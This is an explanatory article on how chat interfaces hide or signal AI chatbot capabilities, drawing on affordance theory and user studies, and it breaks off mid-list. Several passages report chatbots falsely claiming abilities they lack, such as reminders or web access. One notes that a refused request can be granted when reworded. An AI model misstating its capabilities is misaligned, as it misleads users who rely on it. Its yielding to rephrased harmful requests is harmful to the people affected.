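# Interface affordances and how users discover unsafe or unintended capabilities of AI chatbots

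## What affordances, signifiers and discoverability are

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots generate their replies with a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. A typical chat window has a text box, a send button, a few icons and the conversation so far. Users can ask for a recipe, tax advice or a computer program in the same box, and almost nothing on the screen indicates which of these requests the system will handle well, handle badly or decline.

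People learn a chatbot's abilities and limits by trying things, copying other people and believing the chatbot's descriptions of itself. Some of what they discover is useful, some is unintended by the makers, and some can harm the user or other people. Several fields study how the interface shapes this process, but most of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of perception and from design, where researchers developed it by studying floors, doors and computer screens decades before today's chatbots. The central word, "affordance", has had at least two conflicting meanings.

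### Gibson's definition

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it provides to an animal, "either for good or ill". In his opening example, ground that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, wide enough and rigid enough lets an animal stand on it. A physicist could measure all four properties, but whether the ground is wide and rigid enough depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Similarly, a firm surface at knee height is a seat, but knee height is different for an adult and a child. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and an animal, and nobody can find it by inspecting the thing alone.

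Gibson insisted that this relation holds whether or not anyone perceives it, and that it stays the same when the creature's needs change. The earlier psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox attracts a person only while they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that for anyone who writes letters where a postal service exists, the postbox always affords posting them, and only the person's attention to it changes.

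Gibson's phrase "for good or ill" means that affordances can be harmful as well as useful. A knife affords cutting, but also being cut if someone handles it differently. The edge of a cliff affords walking along it and falling off it. Gibson also described dangers that people fail to see, such as a closed glass door that an adult mistakes for an open doorway and walks into. He remarked that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the injury.

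McGrenere and Ho (2000) pointed out in *Affordances* that Gibson's affordances are all-or-nothing, so a person either can climb a stair or cannot. The ecological psychologist William Warren instead graded the affordance using the ratio π = R/L, where R is the height of the step and L is the length of the climber's leg. At one value of π, the climber uses the least energy to gain a given height, and at a larger, critical value, the climber can no longer go up on two legs. Software affordances can also be graded. An accountant may get a working spreadsheet formula from a chatbot with one request, while someone who doesn't know the name of what they want may need twenty messages or give up.

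### Norman's borrowing and his correction

The cognitive psychologist Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*. He argued that people can manage with objects they have never seen before because much of the information they need is in the object's appearance. This changed the word's meaning. McGrenere and Ho quote his original definition, which covers "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", and an endnote in which he wrote that affordances result from people's mental interpretation of things, based on past experience. Under Gibson's definition, a door with neither a handle nor a plate affords opening as long as the person can open it, but in Norman's 1988 usage the affordance is absent until something about the door shows which way it opens and the person has learned to read that sign.

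The looser meaning spread quickly among people who designed screens. They began to say "I put an affordance there" when they had drawn an icon or a circle to show where the user should click. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, objected that they had not added an affordance, because a user with a mouse can already click on every pixel of a screen. The drawing only shows where clicking has an effect, and the user understands it through learned convention. Norman blamed himself for the confusion, because he had been talking about *perceived* affordances all along and should have written so. He now argued that designers should ask whether the user perceives that clicking on an object is a useful action with a known outcome.

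McGrenere and Ho reviewed 19 papers, most of them from the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. Eight used "affordance" in Gibson's sense, six in Norman's original sense and five in neither. One of those five used it to mean an object itself, an on-screen joystick. The sample is small, and McGrenere and Ho sorted the papers only loosely, but a reader of that literature could not assume that two papers on affordances were about the same thing.

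Norman (2008), *Signifiers, not affordances*, uses the term *signifier* for any perceptible cue that a person can interpret meaningfully, whether or not somebody put it there on purpose. A crowd on a railway platform is a signifier that the train has not yet left, and a worn track across a field is a signifier of a shortcut. Norman (2013), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the first chapter of his revised book, distinguishes signifiers from affordances with the example of a restaurant app. Swiping left or right brought up another restaurant, swiping up brought up the menu, and swiping down showed which friends were there. Users found the other restaurants but not the menus or the friends. Adding labelled arrows would give the app signifiers but no new affordances, because the swipes already worked.

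Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) argue that many current uses of "affordance" in human-computer interaction are incompatible with Gibson's concept, and that his concept, which concerns animals in their surroundings, has limited relevance to the field. The objection has some force for a chat window, where a user acts through language and convention and hardly anything resembles standing on a floor. But Gibson's idea that an action can be possible while nobody knows about it still applies to software, and it is the important part of his concept for chatbots.

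An affordance is an action that a thing makes possible for a particular user, whether or not the user notices it. A signifier is a perceptible sign, such as a label, button or example, that shows the user an action is possible. Papers on auditing AI systems also use "affordances" in a different sense, to mean the resources available to an AI system itself, such as tools or internet access.

### Gaver's four cases

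Eight years before Norman's protest, Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, distinguished whether an action is possible from whether any available information suggests it. The yes-or-no answers to these two questions give four cases, which apply to a chat window much as they do to a door.

| Case | Possible? | Suggested? | On a door | On a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Yes | Yes | A vertical handle on a door that opens with a pull | An upload button in a product that accepts files |
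| Hidden affordance | Yes | No | A door flush with the panelling of a room | An ability to move a song's chords into another key, which nothing in the window mentions |
| False affordance | No | Yes | A vertical handle on a locked door | A reply that ends with an offer to remind the user at nine tomorrow, in a product with no timer |
| Correct rejection | No | No | A hinged door that neither slides up into the ceiling nor looks as if it might | Watering the user's plants, which the chatbot cannot do and nobody asks of it |

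"Perceptible" in this grid means that the information is there, even if a user overlooks it. A visible upload button is perceptible even to someone who has never noticed it.

Software had hidden affordances long before language models. Gaver discusses on-screen buttons that MacLean and colleagues built so that users could move and edit them. Non-technical users understood at once that they could press the buttons, but did not spontaneously change them. Gaver attributes this to the buttons being drawn as solid raised blocks, which look like something to press but not something to take apart.

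False affordances are more contentious. McGrenere and Ho call the category problematic. One difficulty is that, under Gibson's definition, an impossible action is not an affordance at all, so only the information suggesting it is false. Gibson wrote of "misinformation" in such cases. The term is still useful if it is understood to describe a misleading sign. It also covers controls that do something other than what they suggest. For example, Norman owned a refrigerator with one control marked for the freezer and another for the fresh food, but it had only one thermostat and one cooling unit, and each control changed the temperature of both compartments.

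A person who pulls at a locked door learns of the mistake within a second, but a user who accepts the chatbot's offer of a reminder gets, at most, another friendly sentence. The user finds out the next day, when nine o'clock passes without a reminder, or perhaps never connects the missed appointment with the chatbot.

Signs can also suggest that an action is impossible when it is possible. In a public park, Norman saw a row of vertical pipes that seemed to block cars from a service road, then watched a park vehicle drive straight through them. The pipes were made of rubber, but drivers who didn't know this turned back. In Gaver's terms, this is a hidden affordance combined with a false sign. A chatbot creates the same situation when it says it cannot read a photograph in a product where it can. Most users will believe the reply and stop trying.

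### How people discover what a thing can do

Norman's 2013 chapter defines discoverability as whether a person can figure out which actions are possible, and where and how to perform them. Norman describes a friend who got trapped between two rows of glass doors at a European post office. The doors had no visible hinges or pillars. The friend had drifted to one side and pushed on the hinged edges, and when nothing moved, he concluded that the doors were locked. He got out by following a group of people who walked through nearby. Norman himself once tried to empty a sink in a London hotel room by levering up the stopper with a spoon, then learned at the front desk that he had to push it down.

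People generally find hidden affordances by exploring, copying others or asking, and Gaver described how exploration can work step by step. A pivoting door handle looks graspable but gives no visual hint that it turns. Someone who grasps it may press down by chance and feel it turn, and the turned handle is then in a good position for pulling. Gaver called these affordances sequential because acting on one that is perceptible produces information about the next. Conversation is highly sequential in this sense, since every reply gives the user new material from which to guess at a further request. Exploring by conversation is easy but not very trustworthy because a chatbot, unlike a door handle, can make false statements about what it does.

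Users leave traces that show later users what is possible. Norman photographed a wall at a Korean university that was meant to keep people from falling down a stair shaft. Its top happened to be flat, and once somebody had left an empty drink container on it, others took the container as a sign that they could leave theirs there, and did. A screenshot of a surprising chatbot reply, posted where many people see it, works in much the same way. It doesn't change what the system can do, but it greatly increases the number of people who know about one of its abilities.

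### Mental models and the two gulfs

A mental model is a user's understanding of what a system is, what it can do and how it will respond. It can be useful without being accurate. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman described the mental models he had observed across many tasks and people. They are incomplete and unstable, because people forget details of systems they have not used for a while. They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They are also "unscientific", in that people keep superstitious habits they know are unnecessary, because the habits take little effort and save thought. A chatbot user who starts every request with the same phrase because it once got a good answer would fit this description.

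Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguished the designer's conception of a system (the design model) from the user's conception (the user's model). Users have no direct access to the design model, so they form their own model from the system image, which is everything they can encounter of the system. Norman included the controls, manuals, help facilities, error messages and the text that the system puts out. That text is a small part of a word processor's system image but nearly all of a chatbot's. When a user asks a chatbot what it can do, the answer becomes part of the system image, even if it is wrong.

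Norman thought a good system image was feasible for specialised tools such as spreadsheets, but that creating one for general-purpose systems with almost unlimited users and uses was complex and "perhaps undoable". Language models make it harder still. Training determines much of their behaviour, and their makers discover some of it only by testing, so even the makers' own design model is incomplete.

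The same chapter introduces the two gulfs. A person has goals in their own terms, while a system has controls and states in its terms. The gulf of execution is the distance from the goal to the actions that the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance back, from what the system displays to a judgement of whether the goal has come any nearer. Norman broke the round trip into seven approximate stages:

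1. establishing the goal
2. forming an intention
3. specifying a sequence of actions
4. executing it
5. perceiving the state of the system
6. interpreting that state
7. evaluating it against the goal

He added that real activity skips and repeats stages.

His worked example is a letter that does not look right. The writer wants to improve it, decides to replace the indented paragraphs with block ones, works out that every ".pp" in the source file must become ".sp", makes the changes, and then has to format and print the file to see whether the letter looks better. With a chatbot, the writer can type "make this letter look better" instead of editing the codes. This closes much of the gulf of execution, but the writer still has to know that such a request is possible and put it into words, a difficulty that later researchers named the gulf of envisioning.

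The gulf of evaluation does not close in the same way. The writer can see at a glance whether paragraphs have indents, but not whether a letter has been shortened without weakening its legal argument, because a fluent paragraph looks the same either way. A user who cannot tell may accept a wrong output (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance), and researchers can measure both. A correct mental model does not remove the difficulty. Norman was confident that he understood his refrigerator but still could not set it, because he could not tell which control worked the thermostat and each adjustment took 24 hours to show its effect.

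### The model, the product and the user's belief

The word "chatbot" refers to both the language model and the product that people use. The model has whatever abilities its training gave it. The product is the model plus everything a company adds to it, which can include hidden instructions, filters, connected tools, buttons and account-based limits. Users' beliefs about what the chatbot can do are separate from both.

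Suppose a bank puts a general-purpose language model behind the help window on its website and instructs it to discuss only bank accounts. The model can write a sonnet, but the help window won't produce one if the instruction works. A customer who has only asked about overdrafts may think the window is a list of stock answers. That customer underestimates the model but is right, more or less by luck, about what the window will do. Another customer, who uses the same model at home, knows what the model can do but wrongly expects the window to do the same.

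Strictly speaking, an affordance depends on both the product and the person using it. A laboratory test of the model alone can therefore overstate what ordinary users are able to do with the product, and a company's feature list can understate it if the product allows more than the company listed. The company can also replace the model without changing the chat interface. The affordances then change while the signifiers stay the same, and a user's mental model goes out of date without warning.

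### Unintended and unsafe capabilities

If the bank's instruction fails and the help window produces a sonnet, the window has an unintended capability, meaning something a system can do that its maker did not plan for or did not mean to offer. The sonnet is harmless. An unsafe capability is something a system will do that can harm the user or other people, whether or not the maker intended it. For example, a maker might deliberately add a button that summarises the leaflet from a box of medicine. If a summary leaves out the warning that two drugs do not mix, a patient who relies on it may come to serious harm.

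Some capabilities are both unintended and unsafe. For example, a tool that describes photographs for blind users might also name strangers in the street. Its maker did not mean to offer this capability, and it exposes those strangers to anyone who wants to follow them.

Whether a capability is hidden is a separate question from whether it is unsafe or unintended. Makers conceal some functions on purpose. Norman's *Affordances and Design* mentions "back doors" for the people who maintain a system, which the average user should not know about. An unintended use can also be common knowledge, as it was on the Korean wall once the containers had piled up. The interface shows whether a capability is hidden, and what happens to people shows whether it is unsafe. Establishing that it is unintended requires knowing what the maker planned, which outsiders can often only infer from documents and from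 how the company reacts. It also requires specifying which maker, because the company that trained the bank's model meant it to write poetry and the bank did not.

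## What design theory predicts about an empty chat box

Most of what a general-purpose chatbot can do is a hidden affordance. Design theorists have tried to work out how this affects users, mostly through argument rather than measurement, but their arguments are specific enough to yield testable predictions.

### The gulf of envisioning

In Norman's seven stages of action, a person who has a goal must next form an intention. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that interface researchers mostly took this stage for granted. Someone who clicks "Bold" in a word processor has already decided to make a word bold, so the designer only has to make the button easy to find. With a language model, the user acts almost entirely by putting the intention into words, so forming the intention becomes the hard part. Subramonyam and colleagues use "gulf of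 envisioning" to mean the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that will get a good result. They divide it into three gaps, and one of their examples, writing a toast for a friend's retirement party, involves all three.

The *capability gap* is the difficulty of knowing what task to set. A person who wanted human help with the toast might choose somebody who knows Taylor well or somebody who writes well. A chatbot has never met Taylor, but its training data probably included many toasts. It could write the whole speech, suggest an order for the user's own stories, or ask questions to draw them out, but an empty box lists none of these options. The user may also have to break the job into steps, which is hard for anything people do by habit. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

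Once the user decides to ask for the whole speech, the *instruction gap* is the difficulty of wording that request. "Write a toast for Taylor" leaves out that Taylor is the user's best friend and that the speech should be heartwarming, last about five minutes, and include a joke and some good wishes for the golf course. Small changes in wording, such as asking the model to speak as the best friend rather than as the host of the event, may also produce quite different speeches. Users learn this by trial and error, and the version of ChatGPT that Subramonyam and colleagues examined kept no history of regenerated answers for them to compare. Models have since become better at interpreting loose wording, so this gap has probably narrowed the most.

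The *intentionality gap* appears when the user has to judge the finished toast. Someone who typed only the goal, without planning the speech, may not know which story it must include or which joke Taylor would hate, so they will struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how. The toast may be clear, but the user doesn't know what it should contain, whereas in Norman's gulf of evaluation the system's display is hard to interpret. Subramonyam and colleagues expect some users in this position to rely too heavily on the model.

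They accept that a short prompt can be reasonable, since planning takes effort and an adequate toast may be all the user needs. But people who have seen one solution tend to refine it rather than look for others, so a user who starts from the chatbot's first draft may never consider a different kind of speech.

This argument draws on older research on writing, problem-solving and design, earlier findings that people struggle to write effective prompts, and an inspection of existing AI tools. Subramonyam and colleagues report no user study of their own. In one of the older studies, artists who handled and rearranged the objects for a still life produced drawings that experts judged more original. That fits the theory, but the artists who explored may simply have been more gifted.

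### From request to refuse

The three gaps describe difficulties on the user's side. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) provides terms for describing the interface's side. Davis and Chouinard objected to treating an affordance as either present or absent, and distinguished six ways a technology can influence what people do. The verbs they used for these are figurative, since the influence comes from the technology's designers.

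| Mechanism | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design recommends an action, but people can do otherwise | A speed bump requests slow driving |
| Demand | People cannot proceed without meeting a condition | Facebook's sign-up form did not continue until the user chose a gender |
| Encourage | The design makes an action easy and welcome | "Like" and "Share" buttons encourage people to respond to posts |
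| Discourage | The action is possible but takes effort | Gmail's function for unsending a message once lay several clicks deep in a settings menu |
| Refuse | The action is unavailable | Some parked cars will not lock while the engine is running with the key in the ignition |
| Allow | The design is indifferent | A low bridge that stops buses allows any small car through |

The same design can fall into different rows for different people. Davis and Chouinard name three conditions: perception (whether the person knows about the function), dexterity (whether they have the physical and mental skill to use it) and cultural and institutional legitimacy (whether other people and institutions support them in using it). The same stairs encourage one person to climb and refuse a wheelchair user. A car allows a licensed person to drive and at least discourages an unlicensed one. Davis told Laddapong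 (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that the conditions are meant to remove the assumption of a universal user. She later applied the framework to AI systems in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*.

The framework departs from Gibson on how to treat functions that users don't know about. Neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about Gmail's unsend function while it was buried in the menu, so they conclude that Gmail refused it to them. For Gibson, the action was possible all along, which makes it a hidden affordance. The difference matters for chatbots because a user can start using a hidden affordance after one sentence from a friend, which wouldn't help if the function didn't exist.

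An empty text box mostly *allows*. It accepts requests for sonnets and tax advice alike, so the outcome depends heavily on the three conditions: whether the user thinks of the request, can word it, and feels entitled to make it. An employee whose company bans chatbots may not feel entitled.

A suggested prompt, such as "Plan a week of meals", is a *request* that the user can ignore. It closes the capability gap for one task and gives the user a first wording, but it helps little beyond that. Subramonyam and colleagues found that ChatGPT's example prompts were too general to help people plan anything specific.

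A one-click button, such as one that summarises a document, *encourages* use of a function by making it visible and removing the need to write a prompt. It probably also makes the function seem legitimate, since people tend to assume a company approves of what it puts on a button.

A chatbot's refusal often belongs under *discourage* rather than *refuse*. Davis and Chouinard note that a car that won't start without its key only discourages a thief who can start it by rearranging the wires. Similarly, a chatbot that declines a request in one wording but grants it in another only discourages the user. As a signifier, the refusal also shows that the maker disapproves of the request, and it may suggest, rightly or wrongly, that the model could have fulfilled it.

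### A layout borrowed from messaging

The rest of the window also contains signs, many of them from older products. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that the usual chat layout presents the model as a person. User and model take turns, as friends do when texting. Text streams onto the screen as if somebody were speaking, and blinking dots make computation look like reflection. The signs that the model differs from a person are much weaker. In January 2026, Claude's window used the smallest type on the screen for the reminder that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes. So et al. worry that users stop noticing the metaphor and take it literally.

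*Designing Understanding for AI Interfaces*, a master's thesis from Vienna (Delgado Mas, 2026), gives a more mixed account. The most widely used chatbots have replaced the human-looking avatars of earlier products with abstract logos, and their opening screens, with a single central box, resemble a search engine. Only the conversation below follows the conventions of messaging. Users may therefore think of the same product as a search engine, a correspondent and an assistant at once. They may expect it to have current information because search engines do, and to remember last week's conversation because a correspondent would. Some products now do both, but a product that does neither may look much the same.

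Streamed text also complicates the claim that chat layouts signify a person. Language models generate output piece by piece, so the animation accurately shows the process even if it reminds people of speech. Delgado Mas calls this kind of conflict an "explainability paradox". A "thinking" animation is easy to understand but misleading, while a label about calculating probability distributions would be accurate but meaningless to most people.

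The paradox arises within the first of four challenges that the thesis sets out for anyone designing signs for an AI system:

- **Capabilities.** The sign has to show what the system can do, although its developers may still be finding out.
- **Limitations.** Users run into these as a bird runs into a glass door, often without understanding what stopped them.
- **Uncertainty.** A chatbot's sentences usually carry no mark of how reliable they are. Google's Gemini had a function that coloured statements according to whether a web search supported them, but it was inside a menu behind three dots.
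- **Interpretation.** This affects the other three, because people read signs differently. A book icon may suggest reliability to one user and censorship to another.

Delgado Mas would keep the chat window and add signs that change with the system and the user, including warnings that do not interrupt the conversation and a log of new abilities relevant to that person. So and colleagues want to disrupt the metaphor of talking to a person. Their "anti-anthropomorphic" designs would present the model as a power generator or a data centre and display its energy use or its data about the user. Their "hyper-anthropomorphic" designs would exaggerate the human signs until they felt wrong, for instance with a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types. These designs are provocations, and So and colleagues have not tested them on users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026)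 proposes replacing the single authoritative voice with several personas, which might make disagreement visible but would also increase the number of apparent people on the screen.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* They want many AI systems to use sliders, simulations, rule editors and structured queries, with typed language as a supplement. A slider for the length of a toast would show users that they can adjust the length and let them watch the speech change as they do. Such interfaces are less general than a chat box because someone has to anticipate each control. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation benefits language learners and some people with disabilities, and object mainly to its becoming the only option.

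### Five predictions

Together, these theories lead to five predictions about how people will behave with chatbots. They predict the direction of each effect but not its size, and some of the predicted behavior could have other explanations.

1. **Users explore little and settle early.** An empty box gives no hint of what else to try, and an adequate first result removes the reason to look. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes conversational systems as lacking the visible scaffolding of menus, and notes that non-experts explore opportunistically rather than systematically. If the prediction is right, most people's range of requests should stop widening soon after they start. A narrow range alone would prove little, because some people only need help with emails.

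2. **Fluent form raises reliance.** Users who have no standard of their own will judge an answer by what they can see, which is the quality of the prose and the manner of the speaker. People should therefore accept a wrong answer more often when it is fluent and conversational than when the same content comes in a plainer form. The test has to hold the content constant, since better models are usually both more fluent and more accurate.

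3. **Rare capabilities spread by demonstration.** Few people will stumble on an ability that takes an unusual request. A screenshot with the prompt included closes the capability gap and the instruction gap together, and shows that other people do this sort of thing. Davis and Chouinard describe cheat codes in video games in similar terms: players need to know the code, have the skill to use it and belong to a community that accepts it. Use of a rare capability should rise in bursts after public examples. Steady growth with no examples in circulation would count against the prediction.

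4. **Adding a signifier raises use, harmful use included.** A button makes a function easier to find and operate for everyone who sees it, whatever their purpose. Ghosh and colleagues make a related argument about ease of use. They hold that simple requests in ordinary language have let people without technical skill produce faked sexual images of others. A fair test would compare the same capability with and without the sign, because companies often launch a button and a new ability on the same day.

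5. **Constant cues fade.** A disclaimer that appears under every answer gives no information about which answer is wrong, so users have little reason to keep reading it. Its effect should shrink with repeated exposure, and a warning that appears only when the risk is high should hold attention for longer. If a permanent notice worked as well in the hundredth conversation as in the first, the prediction would fail.

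### Why not just ask the model?

All of this assumes that people need signs. A human assistant has no buttons either, and a new employer finds out what the assistant can do by asking. A chatbot can also take the initiative. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) instructs its assistant to ask specific follow-up questions, suggest next steps and offer multiple-choice answers that are easy to pick from. Such an assistant could ask who the audience is for Taylor's toast before writing it. Models can also assess their own abilities to some extent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that most of the models they tested could distinguish, better than chance, between tasks they would complete and tasks they would fail.

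A conversation arguably still needs signifiers, but they appear in the chatbot's replies. When a chatbot offers to write a shorter version, it is suggesting a prompt. Its answer to "What can you do?" is in effect a short menu, because it must pick a handful of items from thousands. Users have to suspect that any other ability exists before they can ask about it.

The answers are also unreliable. Barkan and colleagues found every model overconfident, so a model's "yes, I can" is less reliable than its "no". *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used nine evaluations to test whether models could predict their own conduct, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking them about capable AI agents in general produced a similar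 correlation of 0.28. These results concern tendencies rather than abilities, but they suggest that a model's self-description draws mostly on a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined public logs of a chatbot that could not browse the web, run code or produce images, and identified 450 programming conversations in which a user's prompt assumed it had such an ability. The chatbot explicitly said that it could not do something in 138 of them, or 30.7%. The share was 62.9% when users wanted images or other non-text output, but 25.3% when they wanted web access, which is much easier to fake in text. When users asked directly what the chatbot could do, it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked. The count misses subtler admissions. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from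 2023 and 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

No model, old or new, can learn from its training whether a product has web access, because that depends on the product. A company can list the connected tools in the model's hidden instructions, which should prevent many false answers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend also showing the tools outside the conversation, with icons or a standard specification sheet that also lists missing features that users often assume are there.

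### Does the interface matter much beside the model?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still think interface design is a minor factor. Chat windows have changed little since 2022, while the models behind them, and what people can do with them, have changed enormously. No interface can get a working program out of a model that cannot code, and if a model reliably declines a dangerous request, it hardly matters how many people think of making it. Even Ghosh and colleagues, who blame the chatbot format for a great deal, separate harms that arise in the model from harms that arise in the interface or in deployment. By their account, a better-designed chatbot would still have an opaque language model.

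This objection is right about which actions are possible. It is weaker on who finds those actions, how often people perform them and whether they believe the results, which are what the five predictions cover. The effects of the model and the interface also depend on each other. A more capable model behind the same empty box has more hidden affordances, so signs and demonstrations can reveal more.

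Some direct evidence suggests that testing the model alone is not enough. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, found differences between the chat product and the API, the channel through which other software sends requests to a model. It concludes that researchers should study the "model-interface pair". However, a chat product can differ from the API in its hidden instructions and filters as well as its visible layout, and the audit also found that the same nominal model behaved differently at different times. The audit therefore supports the claim that the product matters, but does not show how much of the difference comes from anything a user can see.

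If a maker removes only the button for an unsafe capability, fewer users will find it until somebody posts a prompt that works. Removing the capability from the model protects people from every user, including those who would have found it without help.

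## Interviews and surveys of what people think a chatbot can do

What people believe a chatbot is affects how widely they explore it and how far they trust it. Interviews and surveys are the most direct way to learn what users believe, and they can also record the words users choose and the reasons they give. They are weaker evidence of what users do and how often, because people forget, guess and tidy up their answers. These methods also rarely establish what caused a belief.

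### Voice assistants before chatbots

Yankelovich pointed out in 1996 that speech interfaces hide their functions much as a typed command line does, and that people who start speaking to a system tend to assume it has abilities it lacks. *Conversational User Interfaces for Blind Knowledge Workers* (2020) recounts her argument and applies it to office printers, which may have a built-in stapler that many users don't know about. Yankelovich's remedy was to word the system's spoken prompts so carefully that users had little room for free expression, but makers of general-purpose chatbots let users phrase their requests freely.

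*Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) reports on interviews from the early years of Siri with 14 people who regularly used a voice assistant. Ten used Apple's Siri, five Google Now and one Microsoft's Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now. Half of the 14 said outright that they did not know what their assistant could do. This left them either overwhelmed by the possibilities or convinced that there were very few.

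All but one of Luger and Sellen's participants began by playing with the software, for example by looking for the joke replies its makers had planted. Some went on to practical uses such as calendar entries. But the jokes also made the assistant seem cleverer than it was. Luger and Sellen call the jokes affordances because they suggested that further interaction was possible. In Norman's later vocabulary, they were misleading signifiers. A scripted joke was no evidence that Siri could follow a conversation. When one participant asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, it offered to search the web for his second question.

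Most participants formed fixed expectations of the assistant after it failed two to six times at an important task, and many then used it only for simple jobs such as reminders. People with less technical knowledge had started with higher hopes. They were more likely to blame themselves when something went wrong, and they experimented less afterwards. Participants who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less and persisted longer.

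The Google Now users mostly treated it as a voice-operated search box, and none of them called it "he" or "she". Luger and Sellen thought these users had more accurate expectations. This fits the idea that a plainer presentation produces a plainer mental model, but evidence from five people who had chosen their own assistants cannot establish it.

Siri's failures were easy to notice because it misheard a name or showed a page of search results instead of an answer. When a chatbot fails at a request, it often still gives a plausible reply, so its users may keep their high expectations for longer.

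Later studies of voice products found that some users knew there were features they hadn't discovered. In *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023), nine of 15 users described trouble discovering what Amazon's Alexa could do and felt they had used only its most basic functions. Alexa suggested new ones after a command, but users strongly disliked the suggestions because they were disruptive and often unrelated to the task.

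People responded better to hints that stayed on the screen. *Exploring Interactions with Voice-Controlled TV* (2019) describes an interface that displayed possible commands next to the films they applied to, and eight participants said they appreciated these hints. The open-ended search commands made some people uneasy. One did not want to ask the television to do "things it won't do", which suggests that an interface with no visible limits can discourage exploration as well as invite it.

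Not knowing the commands can also be a security problem. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) examined whether people could tell Alexa's own functions from apps made by other companies, and found that some did not know which commands opened an app. A malicious app could exploit that confusion, or users could give one app sensitive information meant for another. Memorising the commands was impractical, since one guide listed more than 200 for the built-in functions alone.

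Better speech recognition has not removed users' uncertainty about which commands work. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) uses language models to handle ambiguous speech, but still leaves this uncertainty as a problem for future research.

### Conclusions from a single try

A chatbot accepts almost any wording, so users have to work out what it can do from the results they get. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, studied how people without AI expertise write prompts and found that they over-generalised from single successes and failures. For example, someone whose first request for a poem in Welsh goes badly may decide that the chatbot can't write Welsh and stop asking, even if it can. Someone whose first tax question gets a correct answer may assume that the chatbot is reliable on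 tax law and trust later answers that are wrong.

One attempt is a poor test of a language model, because the same prompt can produce different replies. People can learn what a light switch does by trying it once, but users who test a chatbot the same way will form firm beliefs on very little evidence. Those beliefs will also differ between users, depending on what each tried first.

In a study that the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published in 2024, researchers compared three interface designs and asked participants to judge whether a language model could help with a range of tasks. The designs mostly failed to change participants' expectations, which is evidence against the hope that redesigning an interface will by itself correct people's ideas of what a chatbot can do. The result is still consistent with the prediction that adding a button for a function increases its use, because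 a person can press a "summarise" button every day without changing their mind about what else the system can do.

### Where people think the answers come from

Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only 3% named search engines. Yet many people seem to think a chatbot works like a search engine.

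Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a survey that asked Americans what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer chosen | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

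The pollsters counted only the answer about guessing words as correct. Experience made no visible difference, as 27% of regular users chose that answer and 44% chose the one about a database.

Mishra is concerned that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will take generated text for verified fact. This is plausible, but these figures do not show whether those people check answers less. None of the four options describes well the many current products that search the web and then have the model write an answer from the results. A person can also correctly answer that a chatbot predicts words without knowing which tasks it will do well.

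*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports on interviews about Microsoft's Copilot. Participants knew that Copilot could make things up and that they needed to check its answers. Many expected the answers to come from authoritative sources, but when interviewers pressed them, they became unsure whether the software could tell a reputable link from a bad one. One participant assumed that an answer about honey contained whatever most writing about honey had in common.

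Many of these people would check an answer with the same search engines they believed Copilot had used to produce it. This can still be a useful check, because a page of search results shows who published each claim. But an error that many websites repeat could appear in both Copilot's answer and the search results.

People may also know that they should check a chatbot's output and still not do it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), based on a US survey, notes that survey respondents may misunderstand a question, settle for the first adequate answer or copy their replies to open-ended questions from elsewhere. People may also overstate a habit that they consider responsible. Researchers can observe behaviour more directly by having people think aloud as they work, as Kim and colleagues did, or by reading usage logs, as Zhu and colleagues did.

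People's beliefs about chatbots also change with what they hear. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared different messages about language models and found that describing the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. Survey answers may therefore partly reflect recent advertising, and respondents may not know where their beliefs came from.

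### Memory, deletion and privacy

A chatbot's memory is harder to picture than a web search, because it works between conversations and mostly out of sight. ChatGPT's memory feature extracts information from a user's conversations, stores it and adds it to later prompts as context. Engineers call this kind of lookup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about the feature and found four broad positions:

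- Memory lasts for one conversation only. People who believed this would start a new chat to clear the system's memory when it got stuck on a bad instruction.
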